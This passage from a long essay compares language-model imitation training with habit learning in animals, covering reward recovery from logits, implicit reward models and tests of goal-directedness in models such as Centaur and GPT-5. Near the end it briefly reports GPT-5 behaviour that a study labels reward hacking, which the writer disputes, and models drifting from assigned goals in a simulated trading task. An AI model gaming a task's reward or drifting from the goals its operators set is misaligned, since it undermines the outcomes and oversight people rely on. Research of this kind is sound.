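apart from the effect of the complexity penalty. The controller's probability has replaced the 1 or 0 of a single action. Since the controller takes action b with probability π(b | s), the average update is the same as before, with less noise.

Moskovitz and colleagues name this and the complexity penalty as the two differences from earlier models in which habits form through practice. They also connect the default network's error to the action prediction errors in the mouse striatum.

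In one simulation the agent moved around a grid of four rooms. In each episode a cue indicated where the goal was, in the top left corner 90% of the time and the bottom right corner the other 10%. After 30,000 episodes the intact agent could reach the rarer goal from anywhere. The researchers then removed the controller, leaving the default policy to act alone. The agent now walked to the top left even when the cue indicated the bottom right. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make a similar error, heading for familiar places when they should go to new ones.

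The second task was the Stroop test, in which a color word appears in colored ink and a person has to read the word or name the ink color. Word reading made up 80% of the agent's trials and color naming 20%. After 15,000 trials, the default network attended only to the word and ignored the ink and the instruction. This simple policy fails on only 10% of trials, because reading the word gives the correct answer on every word-reading trial and on the half of color-naming trials where word and ink agree. The controller departed furthest from the default on the trials where this policy fails, and the simulated responses followed the human pattern of delays.

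The default network received the goal cue and the instruction in both tasks, and it was copying a controller that used them, but the complexity penalty led it to ignore them. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the network almost always chose the correct action, though its policy became more complicated. The network therefore ignored the goal because it learned by imitation under pressure to stay simple, and imitation alone did not have that effect. A large language model may face much less of that pressure. A model straight out of pretraining resembles this agent without its controller, because no second policy corrects it, but it does not follow that the model ignores cues about goals.

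The agent also reproduced signs of habit that the value-free theory is used to explain. When pressing a lever stopped producing rewards, the agent kept pressing for longer if it had trained for longer. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. During training, the default policy had come to mirror the rewarded behavior, and the divergence term kept the controller close to it. Developers often apply a similar penalty to language models during reward fine-tuning. In a task with two options whose rewards changed gradually, the agent tended to repeat its last choice, and a version without a default policy did not.

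An imitator can behave like a learner with cached values, which complicates the label "value-free". In the two-step task, a standard test of planning, a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but sometimes leads to the other. A model-free learner tends to repeat a first choice that ended in reward, even if that choice led to the less likely second stage. With some settings, the default policy showed this pattern too. Its loss contained no reward term, but it received the last reward as an input and copied a controller that responded to reward.

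### Whose actions

The obvious objection is that an animal's habits come from its own actions, while a cloned policy repeats someone else's. It loses some force once one asks what repetition can do without help. Imagine an animal with a habit system and nothing else, which presses left with a probability equal to its habit strength H. The average change in habit strength is then

$$\alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[A] - H\bigr) = \alpha\,(H - H) = 0.$$

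A left press strengthens the left habit and a right press weakens it, and the average change is zero. Each animal's habit still drifts, and the animal eventually locks on to one lever. With α = 0.1, the quantity H(1 − H), which is largest for an undecided animal, shrinks on average by 1% per choice and so halves in about 69 choices. The final lever is a matter of chance, and among animals that start at 0.5, half end up on each. When a language model samples tokens from its own policy and trains on them with the usual loss, the average change in every logit is also zero.

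The cancellation is exact only when choice probability equals habit strength. If an animal favors its stronger habit more sharply, pressing left 69% of the time when H is 0.6, H rises by 0.009 per choice on average. Repetition then strengthens the habit that is already stronger, but something else has to make it stronger first. This fits with the fact that Greenstreet and colleagues' simulated learner failed when it had only action prediction errors.

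A useful habit therefore needs a source outside the habit system. For a rat, this is the goal-directed controller. Suppose the controller makes half of the rat's choices and always presses left, while the habit makes the rest. The average change in H is then α(1 − H)/2, so H rises toward 1 half as fast as it would if the controller made every choice. In behavior cloning, the demonstrator makes every choice. The habit update works the same way whether the actions come from a controller in the same brain or from a separate demonstrator, because it has no term for who produced them.

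Brains seem to keep track of who acted. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, review evidence that people imitate using action prediction errors about another person's choices, whatever the outcome. This supports the claim that imitation training and habit learning follow the same rule. But studies usually find these errors in the lateral prefrontal cortex, far from the part of the striatum where Greenstreet and colleagues found errors about a mouse's own turns. Because the human studies used brain scans and the mouse study used dopamine sensors, the difference in location is only weak evidence that the two kinds of learning are separate.

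People are also more selective about whom they learn from than a model trained with cross-entropy loss. *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability* (Kang, Moisa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 people predicted which of two images a demonstrator would pick, saw the actual pick, and then chose for themselves. In one condition they never saw what the demonstrator earned, and they did not learn their own earnings until the end. They still chose better after watching a demonstrator who was right at least 70% of the time than after watching one who chose at random. In the model that best explained their choices, people learned how predictable the demonstrator was, and this determined how much they learned from the demonstrator's actions. Magnetic stimulation that dampened part of the medial prefrontal cortex impaired learning from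 the good demonstrator's actions when outcomes were hidden, but did not significantly impair learning from outcomes.

Behavior cloning has no such filter unless a developer adds one by selecting or weighting the examples. The participants in Kang and colleagues' study could also predict a choice without making it themselves. A cloned policy can't do this, because its prediction of what the demonstrator will do is also its own tendency to act. In this respect it is closer to a habit than to human imitation.

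After training, a language model still differs from an animal with a habit in two ways. An animal strengthens a habit each time it acts on it, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes. An animal also forms its habits in situations its own behavior leads to, but a language model learns from other writers' text and then has to continue its own, where one odd token can lead to another. Researchers call the resulting build-up of errors exposure bias, and some have suspected that it is a basic limit of next-token prediction. Foster and colleagues instead expect it to come from errors in learning the distribution of the original text, which would make it a result of imitating poorly rather than of imitation itself.

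None of the habit theorists discussed here claims that language models have habits. *Habits without values* is about the behavior and brains of animals and people, and Moskovitz and colleagues mention artificial intelligence mainly as a field that might use their method. The claim that pretraining is habit learning is an inference from the shared rule, and other researchers have combined language models and habits differently. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a simulated person a habit memory drawn from 571 everyday behaviors, each with a cue, and use a language model to assign the habit strengths. The language model also serves as the goal-directed controller, which proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them against the current goal. An arbiter then weighs those scores against habit strength,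 much as in Miller's model. In this design, habit is something that a language model lacks and engineers have to add. If pretraining is habit learning, however, the agent's controller was already largely a product of habit learning before the researchers added the habit memory.

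## The case that imitation learns values after all

People usually have reasons for what they write and do, and they tend to keep doing what works. A learner that copies a record of their behavior might therefore pick up the values behind it, even though its loss contains no reward. Heylighen (2026) makes this argument informally in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. On this view, language models absorb human values from human text along with facts. They acquire preferences, but not the inherent values that living things have because they must keep themselves alive.

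Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria that lead someone to choose one kind of option consistently. But habits also produce consistent choices, so a model's consistency doesn't show whether it has learned a criterion or only the choices. Answering that requires finding out where value enters training and whether the model stores any of it.

### Selected and labeled records

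Value most obviously enters through the choice of examples. Developers often discard poor examples before training. If w is 1 for an example they keep and 0 for one they drop, the cloning loss becomes

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The weight on a training example acts as a crude reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning this way, with ordinary fine-tuning as the special case where every example has a reward of 1.

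Suppose a demonstrator presses the left lever 70% of the time and the right lever 30%. The left lever gives a reward on half of its presses and the right lever on a tenth. A policy cloned from every press goes left 70% of the time. A policy cloned only from the rewarded presses goes left 92% of the time, because 35 of every 38 rewarded presses are on the left. If that policy then presses the levers itself and trains on its own rewarded presses, it goes left 98% of the time.

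Researchers have used both versions. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a policy for the video game StarCraft II first cloned a whole dataset of games and then trained on only the top-tier games. This two-step training generalized better than training on either set alone. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robot policy attempted each task 30 times and then trained on its own successful attempts.

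Filtered cloning fails the relabeling test from the previous section if the test covers the whole procedure. Changing which presses earned pellets changes which presses pass the filter, and therefore the policy. But the training after filtering is as value-free as before. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise classifies fitting action labels as supervised learning, even when the policy collected the data itself.

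Filtered cloning closely resembles Thorndike's law of effect, since the policy need not store any record of the reward. If the pellets later become nauseating, the policy trained on successful presses still goes left 92% of the time. Filtering therefore adds reward to the learning signal, but it doesn't show that the policy stores value.

Developers can also keep the failures and label every record with its result. The policy receives the label as an input and learns by cloning which actions go with which results. With the numbers above, it learns to press left 92% of the time when the label indicates a pellet and 56% when it indicates none. A developer who wants pellets then gives the policy the pellet label. Ordinary text contains informal labels of this kind, such as a review score or a remark that a repair failed.

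A policy trained on outcome labels learns something about outcomes that a habit does not include. But the label records only whether a pellet arrived, not whether anyone wanted it. If pellets are later devalued, something outside this training has to stop setting them as the policy's target.

### Recovering a reward from the logits

A more ambitious argument is that even unfiltered imitation recovers values. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a given reward. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that next-token prediction already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem.

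Their theory treats the demonstrator as maximizing total reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Such a demonstrator is nearly optimal, in the sense that it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus the most that can follow it, with the bonus included. If the bonus has a weight of 1, then

$$V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)},$$

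where V(s) is the value of being in situation s. The formula for the policy is the softmax function again, with Q in place of the logits. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore read a language model's logits as estimates of Q. To get the reward for one action, they subtract the value of the situation s′ that the action leads to:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

This step is the inverse soft Bellman operator. The Bellman operator builds Q by adding the value of what follows to the immediate reward, and the inverse subtracts that value from Q to recover the reward. "Soft" means that the logarithm of a sum replaces the usual maximum over actions. The formula also relies on deterministic transitions. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the formula doesn't have to average over possible values of s′.

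To see why training solves the inverse problem, consider what that problem asks for. The learner seeks a reward that gives the demonstrations a high total compared with V(s₁), the value available from the start. For a text of H tokens it maximizes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - V(s_1).$$

Substituting Q(s, a) − V(s′) for the reward and regrouping the values gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bigl[Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)\bigr] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h),$$

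provided that the value after the last token is zero. The right-hand side is the cloning loss with its sign reversed, so a model that minimizes the loss also solves the inverse problem. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal and shows only which reward would then explain the behavior. That assumption is especially hard to defend for pretraining text, which comes from many people with different aims. If half of the writers love tea and hate coffee, and the other half feel the opposite, a model that cannot tell the two groups apart recovers equal rewards for the two drinks, though no writer is indifferent between them.

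### The free constant

There is a further difficulty even if every demonstrator is nearly optimal. Adding the same number to all the logits in a situation leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss cannot determine that number. Suppose we add c(s) to every Q(s, a). The value V(s) also rises by c(s), and the recovered reward becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - c(s').$$

The added difference is a shaping term. Summed over a whole text, each c(s′) cancels the c(s) of the next step, leaving only the constants at the start and the end. If the constant at the end is zero, the totals for all responses to the same prompt shift by the same amount, so the responses keep the same order.

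Now choose c(s) = −V(s). The new Q is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a | s), and the new value is zero in every situation. The recovered reward is then

$$r'(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this log-probability is itself a valid solution to the inverse problem. Li, Xu and colleagues also write their reward as the log-probability plus a shaping term. Once the strength of a habit has settled at the frequency of an action, it equals that action's probability, so the "reward" is the logarithm of habit strength.

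An animal that pressed left 70% of the time purely through repetition would have a recovered reward of −0.36 for pressing left and −1.20 for pressing right. A biased coin that landed heads 70% of the time would have the same rewards for heads and tails. Any policy that gives each available action some probability has a reward of this kind, so finding one is not evidence that the policy stores values.

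The choice of constant can affect what the inferred rewards imply about behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a rat in a corridor takes the left door, which leads to a room with food, 88% of the time, and otherwise takes the right door to an empty room. One account assigns a reward of 2 to eating and none to choosing either door. Another assigns each door a reward equal to the log-probability that the rat chooses it, and none to eating. Both fit the rat's choices exactly, but they imply different choices if the experimenter swaps the rooms and lets the rat learn where each door now leads.

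| | Food account | Door account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for taking the left door | 0 | −0.13 |
| Reward for taking the right door | 0 | −2.13 |
| Reward for eating | 2 | 0 |
| Left-door choices before the swap | 88% | 88% |
| Left-door choices after the swap | 12% | 88% |

The rat is following the food under the food account and acting from habit under the door account. An experimenter needs information beyond the rat's original choices to decide between the two.

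*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) determines the constants using absorbing states, which an agent cannot leave and whose value is known to be zero. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fitted logits from one environment to rebuild the reward for each task, then chooses policies for a second environment where actions have different effects, as they do when the rooms are swapped. If the recovered reward predicted good choices there, interpreting the logits as values would provide information that a list of habits does not.

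When a task's true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the reward recovered from demonstrations. *IQ-Learn* (2021), whose method Li, Xu and colleagues build on, did this using ten expert demonstrations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The recovered and actual total rewards per episode had a correlation of 0.99. However, the method observed which state followed each action, and researchers can't make the same comparison for internet text because the true rewards behind it are unknown.

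### Training on the recovered reward

In the first of two tests, Li, Xu and colleagues used their reward to pick the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that score answers. When computed from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward was correct 70.2% of the time. The same model scored 64.6% when asked directly whether each response was good, and the best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%.

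Accuracy varied widely around this average. It was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. On the hardest pairs it was 49.4%, compared with 57.8% when the model was asked directly. The probability of a response seems to depend more on whether it is the expected kind of answer than on whether it is correct. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so pretraining alone may not explain the high scores.

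Li, Xu and colleagues also gave later tokens less weight, which complicates the result. For RM-Bench the weight fell by 7% per token to a floor of 3%, and in most of their other experiments it fell by 5% per token with no floor. At 5%, the first 50 tokens carry about 92% of the total weight in a long response. With unequal weights, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the scores depend partly on the constants that the loss leaves free.

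In the second test, Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using the reward recovered from its own logits. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was largest on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. They explain the improvement with a theorem about accumulating errors, which gives an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the demonstrator. The bound grows with the square of the response length for the cloned policy, but only linearly after training on the recovered reward.

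It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on a reward that contains nothing but its own probabilities. Write π̂ for the original model and ignore the weighting of tokens, so that the shaping terms cancel. If the new policy π also received the full bonus for randomness, training would maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \hat\pi] + \text{entropy}(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

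where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The maximum is at π = π̂, so the model would not change at all. Any improvement has to come from dropping the bonus and concentrating on responses that were already likely.

Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the bonus with a KL penalty weighted at 0.01. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power of 101. If one response was originally twice as likely as another, it would become 2¹⁰¹ times as likely, although real training stops well short of this. The same procedure would turn a 70% tendency to press the left lever into near certainty without adding any information about what the levers bring.

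Training a model to favor its most likely responses can still raise accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer on 40% of attempts and six wrong answers on 10% each, always giving the most common answer makes it right every time. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same training eliminates the right one. When accuracy improves, the model's most likely answers were often better than its typical ones. We would expect this from a good imitator of mostly competent writers, and a system of pure habits could improve in the same way.

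Li, Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the recovered reward. They compared the trained model only with the original. Comparing it with a model that just searches more thoroughly for its most probable responses would help show whether the recovered reward contributes anything beyond that search.

Li, Vu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with several versions of the recovered reward. Models trained with only the log-probability as the reward won between 40.3% and 50.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models they started from, so this training gave no real improvement and usually made the models worse. The researchers attribute this to a bias toward short responses, since each additional token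 has a negative log-probability and lowers the total.

Their best version subtracted the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, which raised the win rate to between 55.2% and 66.8%. The reward now measured how much the second half of fine-tuning had raised each token's log-probability, or in habit terms, how much the habit had strengthened. In one example, the researchers changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2 in a calculation of overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. The model had clearly learned something about correct arithmetic, but a good imitator of correct solutions would also assign that digit a low probability.

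A version that kept the value terms scored in between, from 51.8% to 63.5%. Adding these free constants to the log-probability seems to have helped, which is awkward for the view that they are meaningless. In theory they cannot change which policy is best. They may have made training steadier or counteracted the bias toward short responses, but the experiment does not show which.

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the inverse reinforcement learning argument but object that the recovered reward measures how likely a step is rather than whether it is sound, a problem they call mimetic bias. In their tests on a 72-billion-parameter model, the method of Li, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 46.2% to 53.9%, and LC-ERD reached 65.2%. The LC-ERD formula adds a correction that cancels the value terms and leaves the plain log-probability plus a measure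 of agreement with selected solutions. Only solutions that pass a check on how they end are selected, so some of the extra gain may come from this filtering, which brings in value from outside the imitated record.

### Rewards that depend on wording

Swapping the rooms has no direct equivalent in text, because adding a token always has the same effect. But a value should also carry over to a different action with the same result, and in language that action can be a paraphrase. If a model values agreement, it should give similar credit to different ways of agreeing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that this is difficult because each change of wording creates a situation the model has probably never seen, so reward scores can vary substantially.

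In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrases directly. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much its log-probability has risen compared with a reference policy. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that summarizes the text. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

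In a controlled experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models almost always preferred the response that disagreed. They ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

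Razin and colleagues trace this to how the two scores change during training. Training an explicit model on one response affects the score of another according to how similar their hidden representations are, and paraphrases tend to have similar ones. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the two responses share tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other tokens that could have appeared in its place, such as "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a response because it means the same thing in different words. Under the habit rule, too, strengthening one action weakens all the alternatives, including those that lead to the same outcome.

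The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognized 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit models, though they could not produce a single correct route.

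The difference was less extreme with realistic data. Six language models trained on general chat gave these average accuracies:

| Test | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording and similar cases. Razin and colleagues do not fully explain why the models did better in those two areas.

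These models learned from labeled preferences, so the results do not directly test the reward that Li, Xu and colleagues extract without such labels. They do suggest that log-probabilities are a poor place to look for values that depend on meaning. The explicit models' success suggests that hidden representations, which group together responses with the same meaning, are a better place to look. But the explicit models learned which meanings to favor from preference labels, and it is still unknown whether pretraining alone stores anything similar in those representations.

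## The case that a language model reads its goals from the context

Even a model that stores no values could respond when an outcome loses its worth. The people who wrote its training text wanted different things at different times, and their goals affected what they wrote. A model that infers from the context what a writer or character currently wants will predict the next words better than one that only knows what people usually do. The cloning loss therefore favors sensitivity to goals, although it contains no reward. Heylighen similarly argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts.

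### The spoiled stew

In a story, Mara has lunch at the same café every day and always orders the fish stew, her favorite. One morning she hears that the café's fish has gone bad. At lunch that day, the text breaks off at "Mara orders the". The words "fish stew" came next at every earlier lunch, but a good predictor now has to give them a low probability.

The story has the same design as the devaluation test, because Mara hears the news away from the café and has never had a bad bowl of stew. To predict her order, a model has to connect the news with what she would get by ordering.

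Suppose that one story in ten contains such news, and that characters order their usual dish 10% of the time after hearing it and 90% otherwise. Across all the stories, they order it 82% of the time. A predictor that ignored the news would settle at 82%, as habit strength would, and have an average loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for a predictor that used the news. The difference is much larger in the stories with bad news, where ignoring it gives an average loss of 1.56 and using it gives 0.33.

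A predictor could get this story right with a crude association that makes the food just mentioned less likely after the words "gone bad". But that association fails if Mara is a health inspector who needs a sample of the fish, because she then orders the stew. It also fails if the reader learns that the fish has gone bad and Mara does not. A predictor that gets every version right has to keep track of what Mara knows and wants.

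*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can predict text better by inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions of its writer. Writers form intentions from their beliefs and desires, and write accordingly. The model has only the text, but these inferences help it predict the rest of a document. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong. The inference sometimes fails. In another prompt, the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and the same model contradicted this by adding that she had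 always made it for them as a child.

Andreas also trained a small model on 10,000 short articles by three kinds of imaginary author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, contradictions included. Nothing in the text identified the authors. After ordinary next-token training, the model's internal state early in an article revealed the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Starting the model in the average state for the first kind made it write statements that kind believed 89% of the time.

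Something similar happens with real text. Andreas recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers set the unit by hand, the tone of the reviews the model wrote changed. A model can therefore learn from pretraining alone to represent how much the writer of the current text values something, but the writer of the next text may feel the opposite.

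### Habit as a prior

A prior is a probability held before some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the same probability revised in light of it. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), habit is a prior over intentions, and goal-directed behavior comes from the posterior once the agent has a goal. The simulated agent computes a habitual intention from what it sees and a second intention from what it sees plus the goal. The same network can turn either one into movement. A KL penalty keeps the two distributions close, and the agent acts on their average:

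$$z = \frac{w_h z_h + w_g z_g}{w_h + w_g},$$

where z_h is the habitual intention, z_g is the goal-directed one, and each weight w is one divided by the variance of that intention. The more precise intention therefore counts for more.

For example, an agent might have a habit of going left (−1) and a goal of going right (+1), with w_g fixed at 4. While the habit is still vague, with w_h at 1, the weighted average is 0.6 and the agent goes right. Practice makes the habit more precise. Once w_h reaches 16, the average is −0.6 and the agent goes left despite its goal.

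In the simulations, agents learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which gave the larger reward. The researchers then devalued that exit by changing the agents' goal from a view of the left exit to a view of the right one. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps mostly switched to the right exit within the first two trials. Those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched much less.

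An earlier version of the model is closer to how people use a language model. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), agents first learned to escape by either exit for the same reward. The researchers then froze the networks and set new goals, such as reaching the place shown in a picture or seeing as little blue as possible. Each agent searched for an intention that it predicted would meet the goal. Success rates ranged from 97.4% to 100%. The agents could do this because their habits already included both routes.

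For a language model, the prompt serves as the goal. The bad news appears in half of the invented stories where the character orders something else, but in only 1.2% of those where the character orders the usual stew. By Bayes' rule, the bad news lowers the probability of the stew from 82% to 10%. A vaguer sign, such as a friend's frown that is three times as common before a change of order, lowers it only to 60%. The prior has the most influence when the context provides little information about the goal.

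This differs from the averaging in the simulated agent, where a precise habit can override a clear goal. An ideal predictor has no such conflict, because once it is clear from the text what Mara wants, how often other characters wanted something else is irrelevant. Real models may fall short, as the default policy of Moskovitz and colleagues did when pressure to stay simple made it ignore goal cues. *Active inference and learning* describes habits as what stays the same across goal-directed behavior. If that is right, an imitator of many people with different goals should form habits mainly where the goal does not affect the action.

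In the simulations, the agent learned its movements through reward, and the researchers chose each new goal and gave it to the agent as a picture. The simulations therefore don't show that imitation alone produces goal-directed behavior. They also differ from the case of a language model, which has to find the goal in the text.

### Planning in text-based choice tasks

Early evidence that language models use outcomes in this way came from the two-step task. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 a version in which it chose a spaceship to one of two planets, where it traded with aliens for treasure or junk. The ship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time and went to the other planet the rest of the time. If the ship goes to the other planet and finds treasure there, then unlike a model-free learner, a planner switches to the ship that usually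 goes to that planet.

Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 behaved like the planner. It was less likely to repeat its choice after a stray trip that brought treasure, and more likely to after one that brought junk. However, a much simpler rule would produce the same pattern. The ships and planets shared names, so a model could repeat the name of the planet that last appeared next to "treasure" and avoid the one next to "junk". *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, would also count that rule as model-based, because its measure is based on whether choices follow the last planet and its reward.

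In another of Binz and Schulz's tasks, GPT-3 favored whichever option it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. They suggest this comes from next-word training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. If so, repetition within the context can act like a habit even though the weights stay fixed.

Centaur is a cleaner test of what imitation can produce. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pretrained model Llama 3.1 70B was trained to predict more than 10 million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss applied only to the people's responses. When the resulting model, Centaur, played the two-step task on its own, some runs were purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as with people. It also predicted people's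 choices in a version about magic carpets that was not in its training data, with an average loss of 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a standard model that combines planning with cached values. Training on the same value-free loss can therefore produce model-free or model-based behavior, depending on whom the model is imitating.

Matching the choices of planners does not prove that Centaur plans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first-stage actions with a model of the task. No standard language model has one, and this leaves open whether the network learned to do something equivalent. The results in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) are more damaging to the claim that Centaur plans. In some runs, Centaur did not change its choices at all after the rewards were reversed. In a card-sorting task that was not in its training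 data, it also persisted much more often than people did with a kind of choice that was no longer correct.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the choices and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. It did so in only 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door and left the key, so it was clearly responding to what the key was for. But 75% of its mistakes in the maze without the door were moves towards the useless key, and Arghal and colleagues suspect a learned association between keys and progress in games. The prior-and-posterior picture would predict this mixture of a strong response to the goal and a remaining tendency towards the usual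 action.

A second network, trained to read the model's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the maze that usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the recovered map. So in some cases where the model seemed not to pursue the goal, it had failed to locate it. The evidence for an internal plan is weaker, because changing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves. OpenAI had also trained this model with rewards, so the results cannot be attributed to imitation alone.

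### When no one sets the goal

In these tasks, the prompt contained the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), players chose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which never changed. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions. The study compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models.

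| Player | Chose the same potion as in the last round | Correct while learning | Correct on the surprise test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it. This is a sensible strategy for a player that wants each potion to succeed and has no reason to expect a test, though Molinaro and colleagues call it reward hacking. That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, because it repeated its choice just as often but almost always failed. GPT-5.4, which used the same web page as the human players, also tended to repeat goals and recipes whether or not they worked. In a second game, players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and lost the contents if they switched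 to another. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, even though the offers often made switching worthwhile.

Repeating an action regardless of its results looks like habit in the value-free sense. When the prompt does not specify which goal to choose, the model's own earlier choices may be the best evidence of what comes next, and each repetition adds to that evidence. But imitation does not always produce this repetition. With randomness in its answers, Centaur repeated itself less than people did, though its repetition rate rose to 99% when the researchers turned the randomness off. The other models had also had reward fine-tuning, which may have encouraged them to stay with a choice that had already succeeded.

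A context can also contain more than one goal. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests in which models acting as simulated stock traders had to switch between goals such as raising profits and cutting emissions. When switching alone led the models to drift from their assigned goal, they almost always described their goal as a mixture of the two.

### If the model only continues the story

Extrapolation from text, as Schulz and Scheuber call it, could explain all of this evidence. A language model's training text describes how people behave, so unless an experiment controls for this, the model may give the expected response without the process that produces it in people. Unlike a rat that stops pressing for nauseating pellets, a language model has been trained on many stories in which people refuse spoiled food, so it may change its order only because such stories usually continue that way.

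The habit theory predicts that a well-practiced action will continue after its outcome has lost its value. If the model stops taking the action, that prediction is wrong, even if this explanation of how the model learned to stop is correct. The prediction is also wrong if the model only predicts what a sensible person would do, because a model that acts on its predictions stops when it predicts that the person would.

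The habit reading predicts that behavior will persist after devaluation only if the situation is defined narrowly, as the café and the waiter without the news. A defender could instead count the whole text as the situation, so that the bad news is another cue, like the meal in the earlier lever example. But then every possible policy is a collection of habits, and the theory no longer makes that prediction.

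The habit reading would be more plausible if models responded only to familiar kinds of devaluation, such as spoiled food, because they might have learned a separate response to each. Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients in one version of their game with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", and the models' choice of goals hardly changed. A devaluation test could also use invented words. If a model stopped performing an unfamiliar action because its invented outcome had become worthless, it would meet Griffiths and colleagues' definition of goal-directed action.

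## When the common action and the right action differ

When the most common action is wrong, an imitator's choice helps show whether it follows habit or works out what the situation calls for. Imitators often fail in these cases, and they may do so either by repeating their own last action or by producing the action that was most common in their training data.

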